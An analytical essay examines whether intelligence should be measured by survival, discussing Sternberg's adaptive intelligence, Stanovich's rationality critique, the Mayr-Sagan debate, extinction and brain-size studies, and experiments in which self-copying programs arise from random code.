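Farmers who overgraze a shared pasture may be very intelligent. Suppose ten farmers share one, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but costs every farmer, including the owner, $20 in lost grass. If all ten add a cow, each loses $100. But a farmer who holds back while the other nine go ahead loses $180, so he can understand all this perfectly and still add the cow. The farmers need an agreement they can enforce. Sternberg could reply that adaptive intelligence is partly a property of groups, and that a village unable to reach such an agreement is stupid. This is reasonable, but we learn little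 from it about the intelligence of any one farmer.

A gloomier explanation is that intelligence eventually destroys whoever has it. Some writers suggest that aliens have not visited us, despite the vastness of the universe, because civilisations ruin themselves before they can travel between the stars. Sternberg rejects this explanation because, he argues, intelligence is adaptive by definition and so cannot be fatal to every advanced species. This begs the question. The hypothesis is that the abilities needed to build spacecraft also tend to produce fatal technologies, which could be true whether or not we call those abilities intelligence.

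Sternberg is most tempted to explain the harm people do to their species by their greed, narcissism or lack of wisdom. He had already tried to allow for this in an earlier theory, which added wisdom to analytical, creative and practical skills. But he came to think that someone who invents a weapon that could destroy civilisation would still count as too intelligent under that theory. The inventor might be highly creative in designing the weapon, highly analytical in making sure it works and highly practical in arranging its delivery, and be unwise only in deciding to build it.

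If we scored the inventor 95 out of 100 for the first three skills and 5 for wisdom, his or her average would be 72.5, well above that of someone who scored 60 for everything. Sternberg says the inventor would rate lower if wisdom were a necessary condition of high intelligence. We could, for example, give each person the lowest of their four scores. The inventor would then get 5, but so would a harmless person who scored 5 for everything. A government would need the other three scores to know which of the two to watch.

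### The cockroach reply

Cockroaches have existed for roughly 300 million years, so if survival were the only criterion, they would be far more intelligent than humans. Sternberg avoids this conclusion by widening the meaning of adaptation. In the narrow sense, adapting means changing oneself to fit the environment, but his broad sense also includes changing the environment and choosing a new one. Someone who finds the winters too cold can get used to them, insulate the house or move to Spain. Cockroaches have some ability to change their environment or choose a new one, but humans have far more.

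This answer adds something other than survival. If one species lasts ten million years by hiding under stones and another lasts just as long by building heated cities, they do equally well by a survival criterion, but Sternberg would rate the builders higher. He can't justify this by saying that building helps a species last longer, since he also writes that bacteria and cockroaches "almost certainly will be around longer" than humans.

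Sternberg could say that intelligence is the ability to change and choose environments, and that the purpose of this ability is survival. Humans would then have a great deal of intelligence and use it badly. This would rank humans above cockroaches, but it would also make the weapon inventor highly intelligent, because the inventor is very good at changing the environment. To rate the inventor lower, Sternberg would have to stop giving credit for an ability that people misuse, which is the credit that puts humans above cockroaches.

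Changing the environment is not always a sign of intelligence either. Corals build reefs that shelter them and thousands of other species, but nobody thinks they plan the work. If we exclude corals because they do not learn or foresee anything, we are judging how an animal changes its surroundings, as we would under a process definition.

By 2021 Sternberg's criterion included more than survival. In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), an article with the same title as the book, he says that adaptively intelligent behaviour leads to the flourishing of humanity and serves a common good. Someone who wins a promotion by inventing a profitable but polluting industrial process does not meet this standard, and neither do officials who cover up a case of sexual harassment to protect their jobs. The cover-up is clearly wrong but hardly threatens the survival of the species, so Sternberg has to decide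 which outcomes are good before he can say who is intelligent.

### How to measure it

A test of adaptive intelligence has to be scored before anyone knows whether the human species will survive. Sternberg considers the objection that we can tell what was adaptive only in retrospect, when it is too late. He replies that we can often predict the results, as with air pollution, and that people ignore the predictions through wishful thinking. When the results are mixed, as with cars, which provide transport but pollute the air, he would score the thinking rather than the outcome. He also allows that people in the past who accepted the best scientific evidence of their time may have been adaptively intelligent even when that evidence was wrong.

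These rules are sensible, and they move Sternberg away from the survival criterion. Under them, the Kryptonians would lose just as many marks for ignoring Jor-El if, by a fluke, their planet had not exploded.

In *Criterion-Referenced Assessment of Intelligence as Adaptation to the Environment*, Sternberg, Chowkase and colleagues (2022) propose a test that would mark each answer against a fixed standard, rather than compare people with one another as an IQ test does. Their reason is that someone who pollutes less than the neighbours may still pollute far too much.

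To find subjects for the questions, they took 40 priorities from two United Nations lists and searched for them on the websites of six American newspapers and two other publications. The top five were health, children, food, water and population, so climate change and nuclear weapons were not among them. The search shows which topics these publications write about most, and they have many reasons to write about children that are unrelated to extinction.

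Even so, their sample question asks what the world should be doing now about climate change, and why. The sample answer recommends solar panels, electric cars, washing at lower temperatures, better insulation and working from home one day a week. Expert judges would rate answers for creativity, analytical strength, practicality and wisdom. The sample answer is good, but someone could write it without acting on it.

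The proposal came without data. Sternberg, Soleimani Dashtaki and Baydil (2024) provide some in *An Empirical Test of the Concept of the Adaptively Intelligent Attitude*, but on attitudes rather than ability. They analysed the answers of 187 students at a selective American university, who rated themselves on a list of statements from "never" to "almost always or always". After dropping statements that did not fit, they kept 28, which fell into four groups. They interpret these as concern for others, self-centredness, creativity and intellectual shallowness.

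The students also took two short tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In Letter Sets they found the group of letters that did not belong, and in Figure Classification they sorted shapes by their common features. They filled in questionnaires on wisdom and other traits, and reported their college grades and their scores on the SAT or ACT, the US college admission tests. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

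| Measure | Correlation with the attitude scale | Correlation with college grades |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom questionnaire | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Letter Sets | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Figure Classification | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| SAT or ACT | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Attitude scale | – | 0.07 |

Scores on the attitude scale correlated with wisdom scores, as Sternberg and colleagues expected, and only weakly with ability test scores. But the wisdom scores also came from students describing themselves, so someone who likes to think of herself as considerate and open-minded would do well on both. The students were also unusual, with an average SAT score of about 1,460, compared with about 1,100 nationally. Sternberg and colleagues call the study a prologue to showing that the scale measures what it should. They suggest that the most important next step may be to compare people's scores with how their lives turn out, including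 how well they look after their health and how long they live.

*Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* describes other research based on the theory, in which people did five tasks from scientific work, such as thinking up alternative hypotheses, designing experiments and reviewing a mock paper. In earlier studies of Cornell students, Sternberg found that scores on tests of scientific reasoning correlated with one another, but their correlations with fluid intelligence were weak and sometimes negative. He admits that the link with fluid intelligence would probably be stronger in a group with a wider range of ability. Scientific reasoning skills matter in dealing with climate change or a pandemic, but the inventor of the weapon would presumably also score very well on these tests.

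Tests of general intelligence have a much longer record. Sternberg grants that they predict many things in everyday life, including school grades and performance at work, at "modest to moderate levels". In the 2024 study, the admission tests, which he treats as rough measures of general intelligence, accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in college grades, while the attitude scale accounted for about 0.5 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because Sternberg does not want his scale to predict grades, and the two fluid-intelligence tests predicted them no better than his scale did in this group.

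He also points out that height correlates with many kinds of success, yet nobody concludes that height is intelligence. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that whatever predicts success must be intelligence. But it does not show that adaptive intelligence predicts anything about a species' survival. To show that, researchers would need evidence that people who score high on it do less damage, or that groups with many such people last longer.

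### Smart people acting foolishly

In 2018, the year before Sternberg proposed the theory, the *Journal of Intelligence* asked psychologists why the world still had such serious problems after a century of rising IQ scores. Sternberg's opening essay, *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems*, argued that conventional intelligence was not enough to solve them. Another contribution, *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, suggested two explanations that don't require redefining intelligence. Problems may have grown faster than IQ scores, and experts who know what to do may lack the power to do it, because presidents and prime ministers make the decisions.

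The psychologist Keith Stanovich gave the most detailed reply in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* (2018). He denies that it is paradoxical for intelligent people to behave foolishly. IQ tests measure mental abilities such as short-term memory and speed, but not judgement or decision-making, which he calls rationality. A person can have plenty of one and little of the other. Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for irrationality in people of adequate intelligence, and explains it in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*.

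Stanovich illustrates the difference with a thought experiment from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which everyone in North America takes a harmless pill at bedtime and wakes up able to hold one more item in short-term memory. Stanovich expects that people would keep choosing the same useless medical treatments and making the same bad investments, but faster.

If the meaning of "intelligence" included good judgement, we could not describe this result as people becoming more intelligent without becoming more sensible. Nor could we study how often the two go together, which is a useful research question. Stanovich and his colleagues have developed a separate test of rational thinking. Its scores correlate with intelligence, but not closely enough for an IQ test to replace it. A study described in Scientific American measured intelligence separately from critical thinking, a skill closely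 related to rational thinking, which allowed the researchers to compare them. People who were strong in either had fewer bad experiences in their lives, and strong critical thinkers did better than highly intelligent people.

Sternberg can answer that many psychologists included judgement when they first defined intelligence, and that the test-makers left it out. Sternberg and colleagues reply in much the same way to critics who would prefer the name "adaptive competence". Stanovich agrees that many early definitions included judgement. But we cannot learn from the history of the word whether it is more informative to measure two abilities together or apart.

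Stanovich also argues that some of the problems on Sternberg's list, such as pollution, involve a choice between things people reasonably value. Cutting emissions can slow economic growth, and charges on driving fall hardest on the poor. Stanovich writes that in the environmentally progressive cities where he has lived, such charges pushed poorer people on to buses but did not change his own behaviour. People weigh these costs differently, and he doubts they would agree even if they were all more intelligent, more rational or wiser.

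Stanovich finds the same difficulty in Sternberg's idea of wisdom, which requires people to balance their own interests against those of others over the short and long term. One person might divide her concern equally between herself and her family, while another might give 80 per cent to himself, 10 to his country and 10 to the world. Stanovich asks where he could find "the godlike judge" who knows which is wiser.

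Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, but people still have to decide how much to give up to make it less likely. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of human extinction this century from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but keep 100 million people in poverty for a decade longer. Two people could agree on all these figures and disagree about the policy. Sternberg would reply that choosing number puzzles for an IQ test reflects values too. Even so, neither person has made a mistake that a test could mark as wrong.

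Howard Gardner prefers to keep values out of intelligence. In *Intertwining Multiple Intelligences and Good Work*, he says each of his several intelligences is morally neutral. Nelson Mandela and Slobodan Milošević both understood other people very well, but Mandela used this to inspire his country and Milošević used it to stir up ethnic hatred. Goethe and Joseph Goebbels both had a gift for the German language. Gardner now answers questions about his theory by asking what people want to use the intelligences for.

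This is consistent with his requirement that a culture value what an intelligence produces, because a culture can value terrible things. It also does not excuse Goebbels. Calling him unintelligent would add nothing to the charge that he was evil, and it would make it harder to explain why his propaganda worked.

### The intelligence of a planet

If survival depends on what billions of people do together, the relevant intelligence may not be found in individuals. The astrophysicist Adam Frank and the astrobiologists David Grinspoon and Sara Walker took this approach in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (2022). They define planetary intelligence as gathering and using collective knowledge across a whole planet, in a way that becomes part of how the planet works.

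Frank, Grinspoon and Walker describe four stages. In an immature biosphere, life exists but has little influence on the planet. In a mature biosphere, living things help regulate the air and oceans, as plants and microbes do on Earth. In an immature technosphere, a species has built worldwide systems of energy, transport and communication that undermine the conditions they depend on. They put the Earth at this stage now. In a mature technosphere, technology would help keep the planet habitable. The international agreement to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer is a small example of what this would take. Scientists discovered the damage, governments acted, and the ozone layer began to recover.

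This version avoids some of Sternberg's difficulties, because it does not score the farmer or the weapon inventor. It also requires knowledge, so a civilisation that lasted only through luck would not qualify. But the knowledge need not be in anyone's mind. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker would look for planetary intelligence even in a biosphere without thinking animals, which is far from the ordinary use of the word.

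Astronomers could predict what kind of civilisation they are likely to find from how long civilisations last, without using the idea of adaptive intelligence. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 technological civilisations ruin their planets after 200 years, and one learns to look after its planet and lasts a million. The 999 would exist for a total of 199,800 years, so at any given time about five out of six existing civilisations would be of the long-lasting kind. If astronomers ever detected a civilisation, it would probably be much older than ours. The prediction would be the same if the one in a thousand had survived by luck.

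## Bacteria, horseshoe crabs and humans: what the record of survival shows

Bacteria have been on Earth for billions of years, so a civilisation that lasted a million years would be very young by comparison. If we judge intelligence by persistence, meaning how long a lineage lasts before it dies out, we have to accept that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on the planet, a conclusion Legg and Hutter presented as absurd.

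Bacteria outlast other organisms only as a group. A single bacterium can divide within an hour, while a giant tortoise may live for more than a century. People who argue from the record of survival often switch between individuals, species and whole groups of species.

### Mayr and Sagan on whether it pays to be smart

In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, first published in 1995 in the newsletter *Bioastronomy News*, the biologist Mayr and the astronomer Sagan argued about the chance of detecting radio signals from other civilisations. Mayr thought it was practically zero. He supposed that 30 million species are alive today and that a species lasts about 100,000 years on average, and guessed that perhaps 50 billion have existed since life began. Only one developed the kind of intelligence that can found a civilisation. If species last a million years instead, the total falls to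 5 billion, which hardly weakens his point.

Sagan thought that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and that fossils show an overall trend towards intelligence. Mayr answered that life on Earth refutes this, because if it were better to be smart, bacteria, fungi and plants should have evolved intelligence too. But other things are not equal for a plant, which would have to supply a brain with energy and could not flee any danger the brain detected.

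A trait can also be rare because it is hard to evolve, even if it would be useful. Mayr offers this as one of two possible explanations for the rarity of high intelligence; the other is that natural selection does not favour it. Brains need a great deal of energy, and he cites a suggestion that human brains could grow so large only after our ancestors left the trees, which freed mothers' arms to carry helpless babies. His 50 billion species are therefore evidence that high intelligence seldom arises, but not evidence of how long a species lasts once it has it.

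Sagan argued that natural selection forces any long-lived civilisation to develop the technology whose signals astronomers are listening for. He put the chance that an asteroid or comet will destroy civilisation in the next century at about one in 2,000. If that risk never changed, only about one civilisation in 150 would go a million years without such an impact. A civilisation that lasts must therefore be able to find and deflect approaching objects, which takes radar and radio.

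Mayr called this totally unrealistic, and asked how selection could make the survivors of earlier impacts develop electronics. He was right that an impact does not cause anyone to invent radar, and natural selection in the usual sense needs many competitors that pass on their traits. But Sagan's conclusion requires only that asteroids filter out civilisations without radar. If this happened across thousands of inhabited planets, most of the old civilisations would have radar, whatever had led them to invent it.

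The filter applies only to civilisations. Bacteria have survived every impact so far without being able to see one coming, and early humans had no cities that an impact could destroy. Sagan's argument therefore shows how intelligence might help a civilisation survive, but not that a species needs it to survive.

### Where "lethal mutation" comes from

In *Human intelligence and the environment*, a talk at the University of North Carolina, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2010) said that Mayr "basically argued" that intelligence is a "lethal mutation". Many people now remember Mayr's argument in Chomsky's words, but the phrase does not occur in the printed debate. According to Chomsky, Mayr also remarked, a little ominously, that the average species lasts about 100,000 years, roughly as long as modern humans have existed.

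In the debate, Mayr uses the 100,000 years only to estimate how many species there have been. He says that civilisations are inevitably short-lived, but he means those such as the Sumerian and the Aztec, which ended while the human species survived. PBS's *Is Intelligent Life Inevitable?* quotes a 2000 interview in which he comes closest to Chomsky's version. After pointing out how many species of beetle get along fine, he says, "It doesn't pay to be smart," which is a much weaker claim than saying that being smart is fatal.

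The stronger claim has spread anyway. Chomsky later called it Mayr's "grim thesis" in *Prospects for Survival*. In *The Astrobiological Cat*, the biologist Predrag Slijepcevic credits Mayr with arguing that big brains lead to technologies that could destroy their makers. *Are we too smart for our own good?* (Resilience, 2025) attributes to Mayr the conclusion that high intelligence may be a lethal mutation.

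Chomsky's evidence for the idea was the failure to act on climate change, which he explained by the way markets work. A company manager who took account of the damage to everyone else would lose the job to someone who didn't. Like Sternberg's farmers on their shared pasture, each manager may be reasoning well. But this explanation makes the danger depend on institutions, which people can change, as Chomsky himself recommended, rather than on a mutation that the species can't choose to undo.

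Slijepcevic disagrees with Mayr for a different reason. He thinks bacteria are intelligent because they respond to light, exchange genes across the planet and regulate the cycles of carbon and nitrogen. He reports that some biologists define intelligence as "integrated problem solving", a definition bacteria would meet. This definition depends on success rather than survival. If an asteroid had sterilised the Earth two billion years ago, what bacteria had done by then would be just as good evidence of their intelligence.

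### The ages of lineages

David Klotz's *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) makes the fullest recent case against intelligence as a way of surviving. Klotz asks whether general intelligence, the flexible kind that humans have, does in fact help a species to last, and he does not define intelligence by survival.

Klotz measures success by persistence, a standard he thinks favors neither clever species nor simple ones. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first oxygenated the air, go back 2.7 to 3.5 billion years. Nautiloids, the shelled relatives of squid, go back about 500 million years, horseshoe crabs more than 450 million, sharks more than 400 million and crocodilians about 250 million. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, so horseshoe crabs have lasted roughly 1,500 times as long.

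This compares one species with whole groups of species. The figure for horseshoe crabs covers the genus *Limulus* and its relatives, and a group survives as long as any of its species does. The table avoids this mismatch by using Mayr's figures for the average species and for mammals.

| Unit | Humans, or the group they belong to | Others |
|---|---|---|
| One species | *Homo sapiens*: 300,000 years so far | Average species: about 100,000 years. Widespread fossil species: millions of years |
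| A large group of species | Mammals: over 200 million years | Crocodilians: about 250 million years. Horseshoe crabs: over 450 million years |

Among groups, the factor of 1,500 shrinks to about two. Even that figure depends on where biologists draw the boundaries between groups, because every living thing has ancestors going back to the beginning of life. When Mayr complained that bacteria had never evolved smartness, Sagan replied that early microbes were our ancestors, so in a sense microbes had evolved it.

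How well humans have survived compared with other species depends on which figure we accept for the average lifespan of a species. Mayr thought that fossil species that last for millions of years are exceptional, since they tend to be the widespread and numerous ones. Suppose that a species faces the same risk of extinction every year. If the average species lasts 100,000 years, only 5 per cent survive for 300,000 years, as humans have, so our record is already unusually good. If the average is a million years, 74 per cent survive that long, and our record is unremarkable but not bad.

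The long survival of mammals doesn't show that general intelligence lasts, either, because mammals lived without it for nearly all of that time. The trait is only 300,000 years old. Wings and eyes were once that young too, and would have looked just as unimpressive beside the oldest lineages then alive.

### Survivors by luck

Klotz's list includes horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria because they have survived. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a strategy only by its survivors. Klotz acknowledges this, noting that for every cyanobacterial lineage that survived, many others may have died out.

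Luck alone could keep some groups of species alive for hundreds of millions of years. Suppose that each species has one chance in a million of dying out in any year and the same chance of splitting into two, and that no species has an advantage over another. After 450 million years, about one starting species in 450 would still have living descendants. If 10,000 such species had each founded a group, about 22 of the groups would be alive today, and we might well mistakenly credit their survival to some special advantage.

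Real lineages surely differ in more than luck. Klotz mentions efficient use of energy, tolerance of changing conditions and robust reproduction, and these probably help. But we can't find out how much by looking only at the survivors. We would also need to know how many equally efficient and tolerant lineages died out.

Klotz replies that the bias does not matter to his main point, which is that some lineages without intelligence have lasted an extraordinarily long time and none with general intelligence has. Both claims are true, but Mayr estimates that there have been billions of species without intelligence and only one with general intelligence. That one species is too recent to have lasted long, so we can't learn from this comparison how general intelligence affects survival.

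The long-lived lineages prove that a lineage can last without general intelligence. It might not need any in a stable environment, where the same simple responses keep working. A brain also uses a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy.

### What mass extinctions test

Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. If intelligence helps in a crisis, cleverer species should have survived more often. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago ended about 76 per cent of species, including all the dinosaurs except birds. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food and to live in burrows or in water. Mammals survived, but they were small and had modest brains, and larger brains evolved only afterwards. In the extinction 252 million years ago, which removed about 81 per cent of marine species, small and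 unspecialised animals again did best. Across such events, the most general advantage a group could have was a wide geographic range.

Klotz finds it telling that researchers do not list intelligence among the traits that helped species survive. It would be telling if they had compared large-brained and small-brained species of similar size and found no difference in survival, but he describes no such comparison. Some of his examples of sophisticated victims are also odd. He cites the ammonites, extinct sea creatures, for their complex way of controlling their buoyancy, but the nautilus, which he counts among the great survivors, controls its buoyancy too.

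The larger difficulty is that no animal alive in any of the five great extinctions had general intelligence, so none could have stored food for a dark winter because it understood what was coming. Klotz accepts this as a fair point, and answers that the actual record still contains no evidence that intelligence helps in such a crisis. That is correct, but the absence of animals with general intelligence also means that the record contains no evidence that it doesn't help.

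### Brains that help the individual

Living animals give better evidence, because researchers can compare species with larger and smaller brains. In *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007) tested whether a large brain protects an animal from new dangers by letting it change its behaviour. They collected yearly death rates for adult birds in 303 wild populations of 224 species, from the poles to the tropics.

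Heavier birds have heavier brains, so Sol and colleagues compared each species' brain with the size expected for its body. A cockatoo, for example, weighs about the same as a willow ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, but its brain is three to four times as large, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007). The researchers also allowed for the fact that related species, and birds in the same region, tend to have similar death rates. Species with larger brains for their body size had lower adult mortality.

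This is a correlation, and causation could run the other way. A bird that lives for decades has more time to use what it learns, so evolution may favour larger brains in species that already live long. The study also covers only adults. A species can lose very few adults and still decline if it raises too few young.

Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, compared the brain sizes of 474 mammal species with their extinction risk on the Red List, the international register that grades species from "least concern" to "critically endangered". They used path analysis, in which researchers draw rival diagrams of which trait affects which and test how well each fits the data. This lets them separate a direct effect of brain size from an effect that works through another trait.

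In the best-fitting diagrams, brain size had no direct effect on the risk of extinction. But mammals with larger brains for their size had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and species with these traits were at greater risk. One of the researchers told Inside Science that energy used by a large brain is not available for reproduction. In an earlier experiment that Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite, guppies bred for larger brains had 19 per cent fewer offspring than guppies bred for smaller ones. In primates, larger brains were also directly linked to greater extinction risk in the path analysis.

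### How a useful trait can endanger a species

Suppose that 40 per cent of the adults in a quick-breeding species die each year, but the species can replace up to 80 per cent of its numbers. In a slow-breeding species with larger brains, only 10 per cent die, and the species can replace up to 15 per cent. Normally both populations are stable, because food runs short before either can grow.

Then hunters arrive and kill an extra 10 per cent of each species every year. The quick breeders now lose 50 per cent a year and can easily replace them. The slow breeders lose 20 per cent and can replace only 15, so a population of 1,000 falls to about 360 in twenty years and 80 in fifty. Although the slow breeders are dying out, each still has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the year, compared with 50 per cent for a quick breeder.

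Natural selection could easily have produced the slow breeders. Before the hunters came, individuals with slightly larger brains may have lived longer and left more young over their lives, which would have spread the trait. Selection acts on differences that matter at the time, so it cannot prepare a species for hunters who have not arrived.

A trait can also spread because it helps individuals compete with other members of their own species. Klotz gives the example of the Irish elk, an extinct deer with enormous antlers. A male with larger antlers than his rivals could win more mates. If every male's antlers grew, none gained an advantage, but all needed more food to grow them. This may have left the species less able to cope when conditions changed.

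Parrots' large brains may likewise help individuals but endanger the species. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* finds that species with larger brains live longer, but notes that longer-lived species are more likely to be threatened.

### A danger called humans

Klotz cites the mammal study as direct evidence that intelligence may harm a lineage. But the threats to these mammals come largely from humans. Of the 474 species, 228 suffered from hunting or other direct exploitation, and among these the link with long pregnancies and late weaning held. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found no such link among 40 species that faced loss of habitat but no exploitation, although one could easily go undetected in so small a sample. They conclude that large brains have become a burden "at present", after millions of years in which selection favoured them.

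The Red List is also a register of animals that are endangered today. Klotz discounts human success because it covers too short a time, and by that standard the Red List covers almost no time.

University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes a fossil study by the biologist Eric Abelson, which covered carnivores over the past 40 million years. For most of them, such as those about the size of a weasel, doubling the size of the brain went with considerably lower odds of extinction at any given time. For the largest tenth of species, it made little difference. Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* reports that Abelson had earlier found the opposite in living mammals, where species with larger brains for their size were more likely to be endangered. He thinks humans have reversed the effect.

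Other work also suggests that slow breeding need not cancel the advantage of a large brain. *Slowly but Surely*, a study of primates, finds that larger-brained species lose fewer of their young, and adds that they tend to have steadier populations, which reduces the risk of extinction. In birds, large brains do not seem to increase that risk. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest this is because many bird mothers have help feeding their chicks.

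Larger brains seem to have helped at least one group of mammals survive over the longest timescale anyone has examined. This doesn't establish the same for general intelligence, because brain size is only a rough sign of what an animal can work out, and extinct weasels could not plan for the distant future.

### Threats of our own making

Klotz's most serious argument, which does not depend on brain size, is that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the existence of the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have lived for 450 million years without endangering themselves. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent agriculture and another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons, and can now also engineer diseases and change the climate.

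The word "only" goes too far. If the Irish elk's antlers contributed to its extinction, the elk brought part of the danger on itself. Cyanobacteria changed the whole planet's atmosphere with no means of knowing whether they would survive the change. Still, no other species has found so many ways to destroy itself in so short a time. Klotz is surely right that the ability to understand nature is also the ability to do great damage.

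It is much harder to say whether such a species usually destroys itself, because we know of only one and it is still alive. Neanderthals, who had brains about as large as ours, have died out, but they had no weapons that could have ended their species. Sagan made the general point about reasoning from one example when he told Mayr that he "cannot have it both ways". If we may draw conclusions from one planet, we should expect other planets like ours to produce intelligent life, since this one did. Otherwise, we cannot use the figure of one species in 50 billion to judge how likely intelligent life is on other planets.

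Klotz calls his evidence suggestive, not conclusive. He says that if humans lasted another 100 million years, that would only begin to be meaningful evidence for the value of intelligence, whereas extinction within a few thousand years would be a clear negative result. But either outcome would be a single case, and humans who died out as a species at 303,000 years would still have lasted three times as long as Mayr's average species.

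### Whether intelligence can prevent extinction

The objection that Klotz finds most compelling is that an intelligent species might deflect asteroids or cure diseases, which no other species can do deliberately. He replies that no species has yet shown it can prevent its own extinction, that any protection must be weighed against the new dangers intelligence creates, and that humans seem to create dangers faster than they learn to control them.

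The first reply is weaker than it looks. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. The asteroid threatened no one, but the test was a reasonable step towards deflecting one that does. A species also can't show that it can prevent its own extinction until something is about to cause it.

The second reply is stronger than Klotz makes it, because natural extinction is so slow. If a typical species lasts a million years, its risk of dying out is about one in 10,000 per century. If humans removed every natural danger but ran a 1 per cent risk per century of destroying themselves, they would last another 10,000 years on average, a hundredth of a typical species' lifespan. Even if a typical species lasts only 100,000 years, as Mayr thought, humans would last only a tenth as long.

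This assumes that the risk never falls, an assumption the third reply addresses. Klotz allows that people can pass on what they learn about dangers much faster than genes can change, though he points out that they spread dangerous technologies just as fast. Suppose only one intelligent species in ten survives its first few thousand years with powerful technology, but each survivor learns to control it and lasts 100 million years. Nine in ten would die out young, but the average lifespan across all ten would still be about 10 million years, ten times that of a species that lasts a million. Someone who judged intelligence by persistence would have to decide whether the average or the usual outcome counts, and could not settle that from the record of survival.

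## Self-copying programs: intelligence as prediction and persistence

Researchers can't rerun the history of life to find out why some lineages lasted, but they can rerun experiments with computer programs as often as they like. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with random code a thousand times and watched for programs that could copy themselves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who founded the Paradigms of Intelligence group at Google, has since argued in a book that anything able to last in a changing world must be intelligent to some degree.

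### From random code to self-copying programs

Most of the experiments use BFF, a programming language with ten simple instructions, such as adding one to a number or copying it to another place. A program is a string of 64 bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and most of these numbers do nothing when the program runs. Each run of an experiment starts with 131,072 random programs, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call a primordial soup.

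In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end and runs it as one program. Instructions and data share the same space, so each program can overwrite itself and its partner. The computer then separates the two halves and returns them to the soup. It also changes a few bytes at random. It never adds or removes a program, and it doesn't reward copying or anything else.

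If a program happens to contain a loop that copies its own bytes into its partner's half, the soup holds two such programs, and each can copy itself over its next partner. In one case the program copied itself in reverse, but the copy still worked because the program read the same forwards and backwards.

Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of the 1,000 runs, and did so about as often without any random changes. They usually weren't there from the start, since only three of 1,000 runs lasting 128 epochs ended in a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

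They found no self-copying programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest they could write by hand was 60 bytes long, and a variant of the language allowed one of 25 bytes. When they put one of these into a soup, its copies often took over. So such programs could last in SUBLEQ but were too rare to arise by chance.

Google's group has since corrected part of this account. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, devised a direct test for self-copying, so they no longer had to wait for a self-copying program to take over. In a BFF soup, the first self-copying program appeared after about 5 million tested programs on average. Generating programs at random took 29 million, but only 94,000 with a better mix of bytes. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find one that copies itself, though it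 is necessary for the copies to spread.

### Whether lasting makes a program intelligent

A self-copying program does very well by a survival criterion, since its copies fill the soup while the other programs disappear. But in a version of Forth, another language that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried, a single byte can copy itself onto the start of the next program. So if survival were enough for intelligence, a single byte could be intelligent.

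The same program can also last in one soup and vanish in another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one copy of the same hand-written self-copying program into each of 1,000 random soups, and its copies took over within 128 epochs in 22 per cent of the soups. In the others, another program might have overwritten it before it could spread. The program's abilities cannot explain the difference, since they were the same in every soup.

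A defender of the survival criterion could judge the program by its average chance of taking over, as Legg and Hutter use expected reward. This removes the luck of a single run, but not the main difficulty. The program runs the same steps whatever its partner contains, and it learns nothing from one meeting that it could use in the next. It therefore hardly counts as intelligent under a process definition such as Wang's or Chollet's.

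### Agüera y Arcas on life and prediction

In the preface to *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), which Antikythera publishes online, Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future". Persistence is part of his definition of life instead. He says life is a computational state of matter that arises because evolution selects for the ability to persist by growing, healing or reproducing.

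He then argues that every living thing must be intelligent to some degree, because an organism has to predict what will happen and act on it to last in a complicated and changing environment. In the chapter *Evolutionary Transition*, he treats the history of intelligence on Earth and the history of life as the same thing.

Agüera y Arcas's best example, in the chapter *Survival*, is a bacterium looking for food. The bacterium is too small to compare the amount of food at its two ends, so it registers food molecules as they attach to its surface and in effect averages the count over a short time. It tends to keep going when the average rises, and tumbles more often when the average falls, setting off in a new random direction after each tumble. He compares this to a baseball player's batting average, which describes past games but helps a manager guess how the player will do in the next one.

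This reason for calling bacteria intelligent, like Slijepcevic's, concerns what they do and not how long they have lasted. The self-copying programs are harder to fit into the account. Agüera y Arcas counts them as alive in a broad sense, along with thermostats and cruise missiles, so by his reasoning they should be slightly intelligent too. But their world is so uniform that they can spread by doing the same thing every time. Such a program "predicts" that there will be another program beside it only in the sense that a key predicts its lock. His link between lasting and predicting is plausible for a bacterium in a changing pond, but it does not hold everywhere.

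He also considers an organism whose internal model assigns a high probability to its own death. Because the organism acts on its predictions, it causes that death. He calls this model less fit than one that predicts survival, and evolution would soon eliminate it. But the prediction was accurate, and the organism did influence its future, so his definition of intelligence doesn't make it less intelligent than an organism that correctly predicts a long life.

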